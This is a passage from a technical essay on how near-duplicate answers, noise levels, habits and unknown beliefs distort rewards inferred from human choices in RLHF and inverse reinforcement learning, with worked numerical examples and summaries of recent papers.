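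These figures are for a softmax over a list of candidates. The tuning stage of RLHF works differently, because developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. The best policy is then a softmax with the original model's probabilities as option weights and 1/α in place of β, where α is the strength of the penalty. If the original model gives each of two messages a probability of 1/2 and splits the first message's share among ten wordings, tuning with equal rewards leaves both messages at 1/2. The number of wordings has no effect of its own here, although a message that the original model strongly favours keeps its advantage. The reward model's softmax has no such weights, so paraphrases among the options can distort the learned rewards.

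### Menus of three or more answers

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) gave the first full treatment of this problem in *RLHF and IIA*. They consider a population with two groups and two kinds of answer. Each group likes all answers of one kind equally and gets no reward from the other kind.

Suppose 60% of people like the first kind, and a menu has two answers of that kind and one of the other. The majority divide their choices evenly between the two answers they like, so the choice shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Softmax can match these shares only if

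exp(R₂ − R₁) = 0.4/0.3 = 4/3

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards of the majority's kind and the minority's kind. The minority's kind therefore scores ln(4/3), or about 0.29, higher. On a menu with one answer of each kind, the shares would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the majority's kind would score ln(3/2), or about 0.41, higher. As with the paths round the obstacle, the kind with more copies gets too little reward.

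In practice, the mixture of answers varies from menu to menu. Let ζ be the probability that a sampled answer is of the majority's kind, and let k be the number of answers on each menu. For menus of three or more, Xu and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, the tuned model ends up producing only the minority's kind if the majority's share of the population is below

F = (ζ − ζᵏ) / (1 − ζᵏ − (1 − ζ)ᵏ)

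F is the average proportion of majority-kind answers on menus that contain both kinds. Menus with only one kind carry no information about which kind is better. If both kinds had the same reward, then under softmax people would choose the majority kind from mixed menus with frequency F. When they choose it less often, the fitted reward for the majority kind has to be lower than for the other kind.

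The table gives the threshold when 80% of sampled answers are of the majority's kind.

| Answers on each menu | Majority needed for its kind to score higher |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 3 | More than 60% |
| 4 | More than 66% |
| 10 | More than 78% |

A pair with one answer of each kind is always evenly split, so the threshold is 50% for any ζ with menus of two, but it rises with ζ for larger menus. When a model already produces mostly what the majority wants, the majority's preference is therefore harder to detect from these larger menus.

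The complete switch to the minority's kind depends on Xu and colleagues multiplying the reward by the number of recorded choices, which makes the tuning penalty negligible as the data grow. With a fixed penalty, the damage depends on α. Suppose the original model produces the majority's kind 80% of the time, and the reward model scores that kind ln(4/3) below the minority's, as in the three-answer example. Tuning reduces the majority kind's share to 75% if α is 1, and to 18% if α is 0.1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes the language model on people's choices without training a separate reward model, fails under the same condition.

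Some other methods can fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning aims for a language model that reflects the range of preferences in the population, and it uses the logarithm of the model's own probability for an answer as the reward. If people choose the first kind over the second 60% of the time, then with enough data each individual answer of the first kind becomes 1.5 times as probable as each individual answer of the second. Suppose there are 10 possible answers of the first kind and n of the second. The total probability of the first kind is then

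15 / (15 + n)

This is 60%, the correct value, when n is 10, but only 13% when n is 100. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, since an idea that takes a thousand words has many more possible wordings than one that takes ten. They prove a similar result for another method, sequence likelihood calibration.

### Concise and informative answers about Oppenheimer

Xu and colleagues also tested reward models of practical size, using the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. They collected answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to be brief, and GPT-4, which tended to give more information. GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators. They told it to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It chose GPT-4's answers in about 70% of cases, whether it was offered one of them or three.

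One reward model learned from 800 pairs of one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, and a second learned from 800 menus of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. On 1,000 new pairs, the first model picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time. The second did so less than half the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. Softmax predicts an error in this direction, because fitting a 30% share for the GPT-3.5 answer and a 70% share for the three GPT-4 answers together requires scoring the GPT-3.5 answer ln(0.9/0.7), or about 0.25, higher than each GPT-4 answer.

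The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The language models are old, no people took part, and the results come from a single prompt, although Xu and colleagues report similar results from other prompts. It is good evidence that ordinary training makes this error when choices follow this pattern, but it doesn't establish how often real annotators choose this way.

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert a choice from a larger menu into several pairwise choices, but warn that this may have other flaws. The conversion works only with the right data. Suppose the developers record the chosen answer as beating each of the other three. The concise answer then wins an average of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 comparisons per menu against informative answers and loses 0.7, so the fitted model still wrongly scores it higher, by ln(0.9/0.7). If annotators instead rank all four answers, and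 everyone who prefers informative answers puts all three above the concise one, the concise answer wins 0.9 comparisons and loses 2.1. The model then correctly scores the informative answers higher.

Restricting menus to two answers also avoids the error but loses information. Halpern and colleagues describe work by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues in which, under certain conditions, asking people to pick the best of three answers reveals almost completely how preferences vary across a population.

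### When annotators disagree about pairs

Near-duplicate answers don't distort the rewards learned from pairwise comparisons if a single Bradley–Terry model describes all the annotators' choices. With enough comparisons, the fit recovers the true reward difference between any two answers. Adding a paraphrase only adds comparisons that are consistent with the same rewards.

But a single set of rewards can represent only some patterns of choice. If people choose A over B 60% of the time, and B over C 60% of the time, the odds in each case are 1.5. The Bradley–Terry model then requires odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for A over C, so people should choose A 69% of the time. A population with mixed views may not do this. Suppose people rank the three answers as follows:

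- 50% have the order A, B, C.
- 30% have the order C, B, A.
- 10% have the order B, C, A.
- 10% have the order C, A, B.

A then beats B with probability 0.6, and B beats C with probability 0.6, but A and C tie. No single set of rewards fits the whole population, even though each individual's preferences are consistent.

In such cases, the fitted rewards rank answers by an old voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the average probability that people prefer it to a randomly drawn candidate, where a comparison with itself counts as a tie. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for a reward model that has unlimited data and can give each answer any score. At the best fit, raising or lowering any one reward slightly makes no difference to the likelihood, which requires

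average of P(y beats z) = average of σ(R(y) − R(z))

for every answer y, where both averages run over the candidates z. The left side is the Borda score of y. The right side is an increasing function of R(y), and it is the same function for every answer because the candidates are the same. A higher Borda score therefore means a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Zermelo, and credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating the result for RLHF.

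By the same argument, copies cannot change the ranking from pairwise comparisons if a single Bradley–Terry model describes everyone's choices. The Borda score then increases with the true reward, whichever candidates are in the average. Copies can affect the ranking when people disagree. The table gives the Borda scores for the example.

| Answer | Probability of beating A, B and C | Score with one copy of C | Score with three copies of C |
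|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Adding two extra copies of C raises B's fitted reward above A's, although 60% of people still prefer A to B. This happens because B does better than A against C, and comparisons with C now make up three fifths of the average instead of one third. The fitted rewards of A, B and C change from about 0.13, 0 and −0.13 to about 0.08, 0.16 and −0.08.

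When people choose from larger menus, those who like the crowded kind of answer split their choices among the copies, so that kind gets too little reward. Pairwise comparisons don't split choices this way, but the copies give one set of comparisons too much influence, which can reverse the order of two answers that have no copies.

Taking a majority vote on each pair before training does not solve the problem. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers do this, and that the fitted rewards then follow Copeland's voting rule instead, which scores each answer by how many pairwise majority contests it wins. If a tie counts as half a win, A leads B by 1.5 to 1 when there is one copy of C, but B leads A by 3 to 2.5 when there are three.

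### Robustness to approximate clones

Near-duplicates are an old problem in elections, where voting theorists call them clones. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Oregon's 1934 election for governor. Two Republicans, one of them running as an independent, together received 182,442 votes, but the Democrat won with 116,677.

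In 1987, Tideman defined clones as a group of candidates that no voter separates by ranking an outsider between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether a member of the group wins, or whether any particular outsider wins. The Borda count is not independent of clones.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapted the idea to reward models. Language models rarely produce exact copies, so the paper's definition covers answers that are close under some distance measure. It also requires all the rewards to stay stable, because tuning uses the whole reward function, not only the top answer.

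In their definition, a method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of answers and every tolerance δ above zero, there is a distance ε above zero that works as follows. When the developers add a new answer x′ within ε of an existing answer x,

- the fitted rewards of x and x′ differ by at most δ, and
- no existing answer's reward changes by more than δ.

The choice shares in the data must match those in the population both before and after the addition, so the definition excludes changes that come only from sampling error. The distance ε can depend on the set of answers.

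Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a copy of one answer can change how standard reward learning ranks the others. In their example, the population has three groups, each of which follows its own Bradley–Terry model. Adding one exact copy of the lowest-ranked answer moves the second answer above the first.

### Weighting the comparisons

Procaccia and colleagues correct the problem by weighting each answer. They represent answers as points in a space, and an answer's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other candidate. Answers in crowded regions therefore get small weights.

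Suppose the space is a unit square with answers at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third answer, at (0.9, 1), changes these weights to 0.34, 0.24 and 0.025, and the new answer gets 0.395. The two similar answers have a combined weight of 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 the third answer had before. The closer the new answer is to the third, the less the combined weight differs from 0.375.

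The weighted estimator chooses the rewards that minimise

−Σ w(x) w(y) P(x beats y) log σ(R(x) − R(y)) + (μ/2) Σ w(x) R(x)²

where w(x) is the weight of x and P(x beats y) is the share of people who prefer x to y. The first sum runs over pairs of answers. The second is a penalty on large rewards, with strength μ, which guarantees a unique solution. Giving every answer the same weight recovers the standard estimator.

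Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted estimator is robust to approximate clones if there is a limit on how fast each person's reward can change with the distance between answers. A new answer very close to an existing answer x takes nearly all its weight from x, and people choose between it and the other answers nearly as they would between x and those answers. The loss and the rewards that minimise it therefore hardly change.

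The weighted rewards rank answers by a weighted Borda score. In the example with A, B and C, suppose each answer has a weight of 1/3 before copying. If two exact copies of C are added, C and its copies get a weight of 1/9 each, and the scores stay at 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47. A remains in first place however many copies are added.

### Descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on answers to the request "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote short descriptions focused on romance, art or food, and also simulated three types of annotator.

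| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

The original dataset had 1,000 comparisons, with each description's topic drawn at random from the three. A second dataset of the same size added a fourth topic, "restaurants", as a near-duplicate of food.

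If annotators always choose the topic they like better, romance beats art 70% of the time, art beats food 70% of the time, and food beats romance 60% of the time. The Borda theorem predicts that the topics will be ranked by their Borda scores, which are 0.53 for romance, 0.50 for art and 0.47 for food. Adding restaurants as an exact copy of food changes these scores to 0.50, 0.55 and 0.48, which moves art into first place.

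Procaccia and colleagues found this change with the standard estimator, averaging over 20 training runs. Romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but art had the highest in the dataset with restaurants. With the weighted estimator, each topic's average reward was roughly the same in both datasets, and romance stayed first.

The reversal agrees with the prediction, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The agreement also suggests that the problem can affect neural reward models when each answer appears in only one comparison, a case the theorem does not cover. But Procaccia and colleagues chose the topics and the annotators' tastes to produce the effect. They caution that ordinary answers to the same request may be less sharply divided, and that their study does not measure how common near-duplicates are in practice.

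### What counts as close

The theorem shows that the rewards are robust to added copies, but they may have been wrong before any copies were added. In the example with A, B and C, the weighted score ranks A above B only if C occupies less than half of the space. If C occupies 60%, B comes first even without copies, because the weights then have the same effect as two extra copies of C under the standard estimator.

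The result therefore depends on how the developers represent answers as points, how they measure distance and what they take as the whole space. Halpern and colleagues conclude that developers using the method don't have to detect duplicates but must still specify when two answers are close. LESS has the same limitation.

Common measures of distance may not match what people care about. The instructions "take the tablet before meals" and "take the tablet after meals" may be very close, since most of their words are the same, but a patient could strongly prefer one. The theorem still holds if rewards change this quickly, but ε may have to be so small that it excludes most real paraphrases.

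The choice of space is also difficult. For the descriptions of Paris, Procaccia and colleagues represented each answer as a point in 1,500 dimensions and estimated the weights from 100,000 random points in a cube. With up to 2,000 answers, this gives as few as 50 random points per answer on average. In so many dimensions, nearly every random point is far from all the answers, so an answer's weight may depend more on its position relative to the cube than on how many neighbours it has. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that the cube may contain many points that don't correspond to reasonable answers. They repeated the analysis with a space closer to the observed answers, and romance again came first in both datasets.

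The theorem also assumes that the data contain enough comparisons between every pair of answers. In practice, a language model often writes new answers for each comparison, so the same pair never appears twice. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping answers into clusters and treating each cluster as one option. This gives more comparisons per option but brings back the sharp boundaries that cause trouble for continuous trajectories. If the developers merge exact copies of C but keep counting every comparison, C still has too much influence, so they also have to give the remaining pairs equal weight.

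A further assumption is that the reward model can score each answer independently. Real reward models use the same parameters for all answers, so improving the fit for one comparison can worsen it for another. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues in which a linear reward model scores one answer below another even though every annotator prefers the lower-scored answer. Weighting the comparisons for crowding does not rule out such errors.

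The weights also do not make the reward equal to the population's average. Suppose everyone values answer b above answer a by ln 2, or 0.69. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose a over b one third of the time. Now suppose half of the population values b above a by 4.61, and the other half values a above b by 0.65. People again choose a over b one third of the time, but the average gap in favour of b is 1.98. Procaccia and colleagues use populations like these to prove that no method can always recover the average reward from pairwise choices, even with unlimited data.

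Some methods avoid fitting a reward. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a language model whose answers people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other model. For a fixed list of answers, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies do not affect it, but that approximate ones can, however close they are. For example, an answer that beats all the others gets a probability of 1. If a paraphrase is added that does equally well against the others and that 50.1% of people prefer to the original, the paraphrase gets a probability of 1 and the original drops to 0, even though the message stays the same.

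### Nested models of feedback

In July 2026, Pitis described RLHF with nested or cross-nested preferences as an open direction, to the best of his knowledge.

On larger menus, nested logit could correct the error that Xu and colleagues found. Take the menu with choice shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and put the two answers of the majority's kind in one nest. The fitted reward of the majority's kind is then higher than that of the minority's kind by

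ln(3/2) − λ ln 2

which is positive if λ is below about 0.58. At λ = 1, the formula gives the softmax result, with the minority's kind ahead by 0.29. As λ approaches 0, it gives the same gap of 0.41 as a menu with one answer of each kind. As with the paths, estimating λ would take menus with different numbers of near-duplicates.

Grouping similar answers into nests probably does not solve the problem when developers collect preferences as pairs, although Pitis writes that it is a remedy however they collect them. When two answers come from different nests, each nest has only one member in the comparison, so nested logit gives the same probability as the Bradley–Terry model. The nests affect only comparisons between similar answers, so the extra comparisons with C remain and B still ranks above A. Developers who collect pairs from annotators who disagree would have to reduce the weight of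 those extra comparisons, with or without nests.

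## Other errors in the model of the person, and how they compare

An analyst who gives near-duplicates the right weights may still use the wrong β, mistake a habit for a series of independent choices, or misjudge what the person believes. All these errors distort the inferred reward, and some interact with crowding.

### Overestimating beta

The value of β determines how much an analyst infers from a mistake. In the laptop example, a cautious person with a true β of 1 takes the wide path 88% of the time, so they have a 21% chance of taking each path once in two walks. The table gives the posterior probability of the cautious reward, starting from a prior of 0.5.

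| Assumed β | After two wide paths | After one wide and one short path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| 5 | More than 0.999 | 0.007 |

With β at 5, one slip makes the analyst 99% sure that the person is hurried, because a cautious person would almost never take the short path. With β at 0.2, the same slip leaves the analyst close to undecided.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulated grids, where the reward depended on the colours of the squares a person crossed. They inferred the reward from five pieces of feedback, using a default β of 1, the true β or a fitted β. They had fitted β beforehand to the simulated person's feedback under four known rewards, with five pieces for each. When the person was very noisy, the default was too high and did much worse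 than the fitted value, which did about as well as the true one. The default did little harm when it was too low.

They also prove that if a person picks an option worth g less than the best one, the probability of this choice under the true reward is at most exp(−βg). For an option worth two points less than the best, this limit is 0.14 at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 5.

Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise analysts who cannot estimate β accurately to choose a low value. They argue this is safe even if the person never makes mistakes, because the true reward then maximises the likelihood whatever β is. But their proof leaves out the normaliser, and crowding can make the claim false. Suppose a footpath beside a lake is worth 2 to someone, each of ten similar routes over a lawn is worth 1.9, and a road is worth 0. The person takes the footpath, their best option. The analyst also considers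 a reward under which the footpath is worth 0, each lawn route −2 and the road 1. If the two rewards start out equally likely and β is 1, the true one has a posterior probability of only 0.33 with Boltzmann weights and 0.65 with equal cluster weights. With Boltzmann weights and β raised to 5, the probability is 0.95, so a low β is not always the safer choice when options are crowded.

### What a fitted beta can absorb

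Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β improved inference for people who neglect later rewards and for people who focus on the most intense moments of a trajectory, but not for people who misjudge the chances of good outcomes.

For demonstrators who both neglected later rewards and focused on intense moments, Ghosal and colleagues report an average regret of 0.37 with β set to 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Regret is the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that the robot fails to achieve. The standard errors are about 0.1, which is too large to show whether the exact model did better than the fitted β. In many of the simulations with a single bias, however, the exact model did much better.

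A fitted β is most useful if a single value describes the person under many different rewards. The fitted value hardly changed across rewards for simulated people who neglect later rewards, but it varied more for optimists and pessimists. Even a stable β may not be enough to identify the correct reward, because when the simulated people cared almost only about immediate rewards, many candidate rewards explained their behaviour about equally well.

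No single value of β can correct for crowding. Suppose people treat the three right-hand paths round the obstacle as one option, and their true β is 1. If the left path is better by one point, 73% of them go left, and the Boltzmann model needs a β of 2.1 to match this. If the right-hand paths are better by one point, 73% go right. The Boltzmann model already predicts 75% at β = 0, so the best fit is zero. Fitting both cases together gives a β of about 1.3, which fits neither case.

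Ghosal and colleagues then told seven people five rewards and had them give demonstrations and comparisons for each. They deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by having people steer a marker that moved six times a second and kept sliding if they pressed nothing. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02), but not detectably from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The largest benefit came when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). If the tests treated the 35 trials from these seven people as independent, the p-values overstate the evidence. The method also requires people to act on a reward they are given, which may be difficult outside a simple game.

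Noise also affects which feedback is worth requesting. In the simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β and less informative at high β. Ghosal and colleagues explain this with an example in which a few extreme choices reveal a lot about the reward and many moderate ones reveal less. A noisy demonstrator will probably make a moderate choice because most of the choices are moderate, while a comparison can be limited to the two extremes. But if a real person treats the moderate choices as near-duplicates, the Boltzmann model overestimates how often they make one and so undervalues demonstrations.

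### A different beta in each state

People are more accurate at some parts of a task than at others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes replacing β with a function β(s) of the state:

P(τ) = exp(Σ β(s) R(s)) / Z

where the sum runs over the states in the trajectory. One person's behaviour cannot separate β(s) from R(s), because only their product appears. Lerner therefore assumes that several people share the same reward but differ in where they are accurate.

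The formula may not represent clumsiness well. Suppose β is 0.25 beside the laptop and 1 elsewhere. The cautious person's penalty of 3 for closeness then counts as only 0.75, and the model predicts they will take the short path more often than not. A cautious person who knows they are clumsy near the table would probably keep further away. Nested recursive logit also lets β vary from place to place, but it avoids this problem by applying each β to the choice made at that place rather than to the reward for being there.

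Lerner reports that, in an informal check, the method recovered the parameters of simulated agents that followed the model. Lerner did not carry out the planned experiments with human data, so state-dependent rationality is still a proposal. It also does not correct the crowding problem, since every trajectory still counts once in the normaliser.

### People who repeat their mistakes

The Boltzmann model treats each slip as independent of the last. Someone who takes a slightly longer route to work on Monday, however, will probably take it again on Tuesday. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, represent this by applying the exponential to policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state:

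p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average, with later rewards discounted. The person draws one policy and keeps it. Each action is evidence about which policy they drew, and the analyst uses it to update the distribution over policies by Bayes' theorem.

Suppose a person chooses between two routes each day, and route A is worth one point less than route B. A policy is the probability p of taking route A. In this example, β is 1, J is the average reward for one day, and all values of p are equally likely before the exponential weighting. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicts route A with probability 0.27 every day, whatever the person did before. The policy version predicts route A with probability 0.42 on the first day, and with probability 0.81 on the fifth if the person took route A on the first four.

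Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. It predicted real players' actions far more accurately than the Boltzmann model. It did about as well as a model trained to imitate people on much more data from the same kitchen, although it had less than three minutes of play to adapt to each person. A robot using it also cooperated better with a simulated partner than one using the Boltzmann model. The large space of policies makes the distribution difficult to compute, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network that turns random numbers into policies.

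The reward was known in these tests, so they are evidence about predicting behaviour, not about inferring rewards. Laidlaw and Dragan expect the better predictions to help with inference too. The effect on inference could be large. Of the two candidate rewards used earlier, one makes the left path better by a point and the other makes the right path better by a point. If there is one path on each side and every walk is independent, five left walks give odds of 148 to 1 that the left path is better. If the person chose a policy at the start, the same five walks give odds of only 2.0 to 1. These odds can never exceed 2.72 to 1, however often the person goes left, because all the walks may follow from a single choice of policy.

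This correction does not remove crowding either. With four equally good paths and all policies equally likely at first, the policy version predicts that the person will go left with probability 1/4. After the person has gone left four times, the predicted probability is 5/8, compared with 5/6 if the analyst had listed one path on each side.

### When small model errors cause large reward errors

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters which errors an analyst can tolerate. Skalse and Abate looked for necessary and sufficient conditions that describe all the errors each behavioural model can withstand in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

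The simplest case is a single choice with unlimited data and a separate reward for each option. Softmax then ranks the options by how often people choose them, for any positive β. The analyst therefore identifies the best option whenever people choose it most often, even if the noise in their choices is very different from the Gumbel distribution.

Near-duplicates can break this condition. Suppose each of the three right-hand paths is better than the left path by half a point, and people treat them as one option. With β at 1, 38% of people go left and 21% take each right-hand path. The analyst wrongly concludes that the left path is best, and would make the same mistake for any advantage smaller than ln 3, or about 1.1 points.

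A method can find the best option without measuring the rewards accurately. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the reward error exceeds a chosen threshold. Their analysis covers optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy behaviour, and suggests that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

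Suppose, for example, that under the true reward and with β at 1, softmax predicts that a person will take a dangerous path 1% of the time, but they actually take it 0.01% of the time. Although the two rates differ by only about one percentage point, the inferred reward gap between the safe path and the dangerous one is 9.2 instead of 4.6. This error is as large as the one caused by a hundred duplicates. The analyst still knows which path is better, but will greatly overestimate how much the person would give up to avoid the danger.

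Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion under stronger assumptions. They measure error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred weights.

Their negative theorem applies to any problem with continuous actions. For any assumed model, any set of demonstrations and any ε above zero, there is a possible person whose behaviour is within ε of the model in every state and under every reward, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of its largest possible value. The demonstrations contain only this person's most likely actions. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. Such a person would have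 to strongly favour one movement over another that is almost identical, so the construction does not describe people who ignore small differences between paths.

The positive theorem assumes that the correct model would determine the reward uniquely. It also assumes that, as the reward weights vary, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c, under both the true and the assumed model. Then, on average over datasets,

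squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where the average divergence is taken at the true reward, over the states that the person visits. With plenty of data, the reason is simple. Moving from the true weights to the fitted ones improves the wrong model's fit by at most the divergence. But if the two sets of weights are a distance d apart, the curvature makes the improvement at least cd²/2, so d cannot be large.

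To apply the theorem to the four paths, let the only unknown be the reward of the left path minus that of the right-hand paths, with a true value of zero. If people treat the right-hand paths as one option, the divergence from the Boltzmann model is 0.144. The fitted difference is ln 3, so the squared error is 1.21. If the analyst considers only differences between 0 and ln 3, c is 0.1875 and the theorem's limit on the squared error is 1.53. Widening the range to between −2 and 2 raises the limit to 7.0, because softmax has little curvature when one option is almost certain. This lack of curvature also explains why rare choices can cause such large errors without contradicting the theorem.

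Crowding is not always a small model error, either. With a hundred right-hand paths, the divergence is 1.6 and the squared error is 21.

The curvature assumption requires that once an action starts to become less likely as a reward weight increases, it does not become more likely again as the weight increases further. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail even in a simple navigation problem. In their experiments with gridworlds and the game Lunar Lander, small model errors did not lead to large reward errors, either with simulated biases or a bias derived from real demonstrations.

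### When the person's beliefs are also unknown

A person may keep away from the laptop because they think they are likely to knock it over or because they value it highly. A penalty of 3 could represent a 30% chance of losing 10 points or a 3% chance of losing 100. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in this room. But if a robot has a 1% chance of knocking the laptop over, its penalty should be 0.1 if the laptop is worth 10 points and 1 if it is worth 100.

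Rawat and Rust show that behaviour generally determines little about a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, the choice probabilities contain 20 free numbers, while by their count the rewards, beliefs and discount factor contain 321. An analyst can fit any behaviour perfectly by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability.

The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that learn rewards directly from recorded transitions also rely on this assumption, even though they never estimate the probabilities. Another solution is to observe the same person in environments that work differently. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant,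 but the analyst still has to know what the person believes about each environment.

If the reward is known, the analyst can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win each game. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the analyst can use the direction of a player's serves to infer how the player thinks each direction affects their chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues conclude that distorted beliefs explain why the players serve suboptimally. Rawat and Rust also cite laboratory experiments by Mu and colleagues (2025), who attribute people's suboptimal choices to beliefs that depart from Bayes' rule. An analyst who assumed accurate beliefs would mistake such errors for noise or unusual preferences.

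Beliefs can also determine whether similar options count as duplicates, as they do in the rational inattention model.

### Deciding what to fix first

The table roughly compares the errors by giving the odds that the left is better in the example with two candidate rewards. Only the Boltzmann weights count the three right-hand paths separately.

| Analyst's model | Five left walks | Five walks on each side |
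|---|---|---|
| Equal cluster weights, β = 1 | 148 | 1 |
| Equal cluster weights, β = 2 | 22,026 | 1 |
| Boltzmann weights, β = 1 | 1,561 | 111 |
| One choice of policy, β = 1 | 2.0 | 1 |

Doubling β, or treating a habit as independent choices, exaggerates a real imbalance in the evidence. In this example, only crowding produces an inferred preference when the person goes each way equally often. Crowding is therefore the first error to check for when clusters differ greatly in size and the candidate rewards disagree about the crowded cluster. The copying test can detect sensitivity to crowding without new data.

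When most of the demonstrations come from one person repeating one task, habit is the more urgent problem. The drop from 148 to 2.0 is proportionally larger than the drop from 1,561 to 148. More walks through the same room will not help much, but demonstrations from different people or in different rooms are more useful if the same habit does not carry over to every room.

The analyst should choose the option weights before fitting β, since fitting β with Boltzmann weights gave 1.3 in the earlier example when the true value was 1. If the robot will face different risks from the person, or can do things the person could not, the analyst should first find out what the person believed. For example, the analyst could ask how likely the person thought they were to hit the laptop. The same conversation can reveal that the person never noticed some options, a problem that no choice of β or similarity-based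 option weights will correct.
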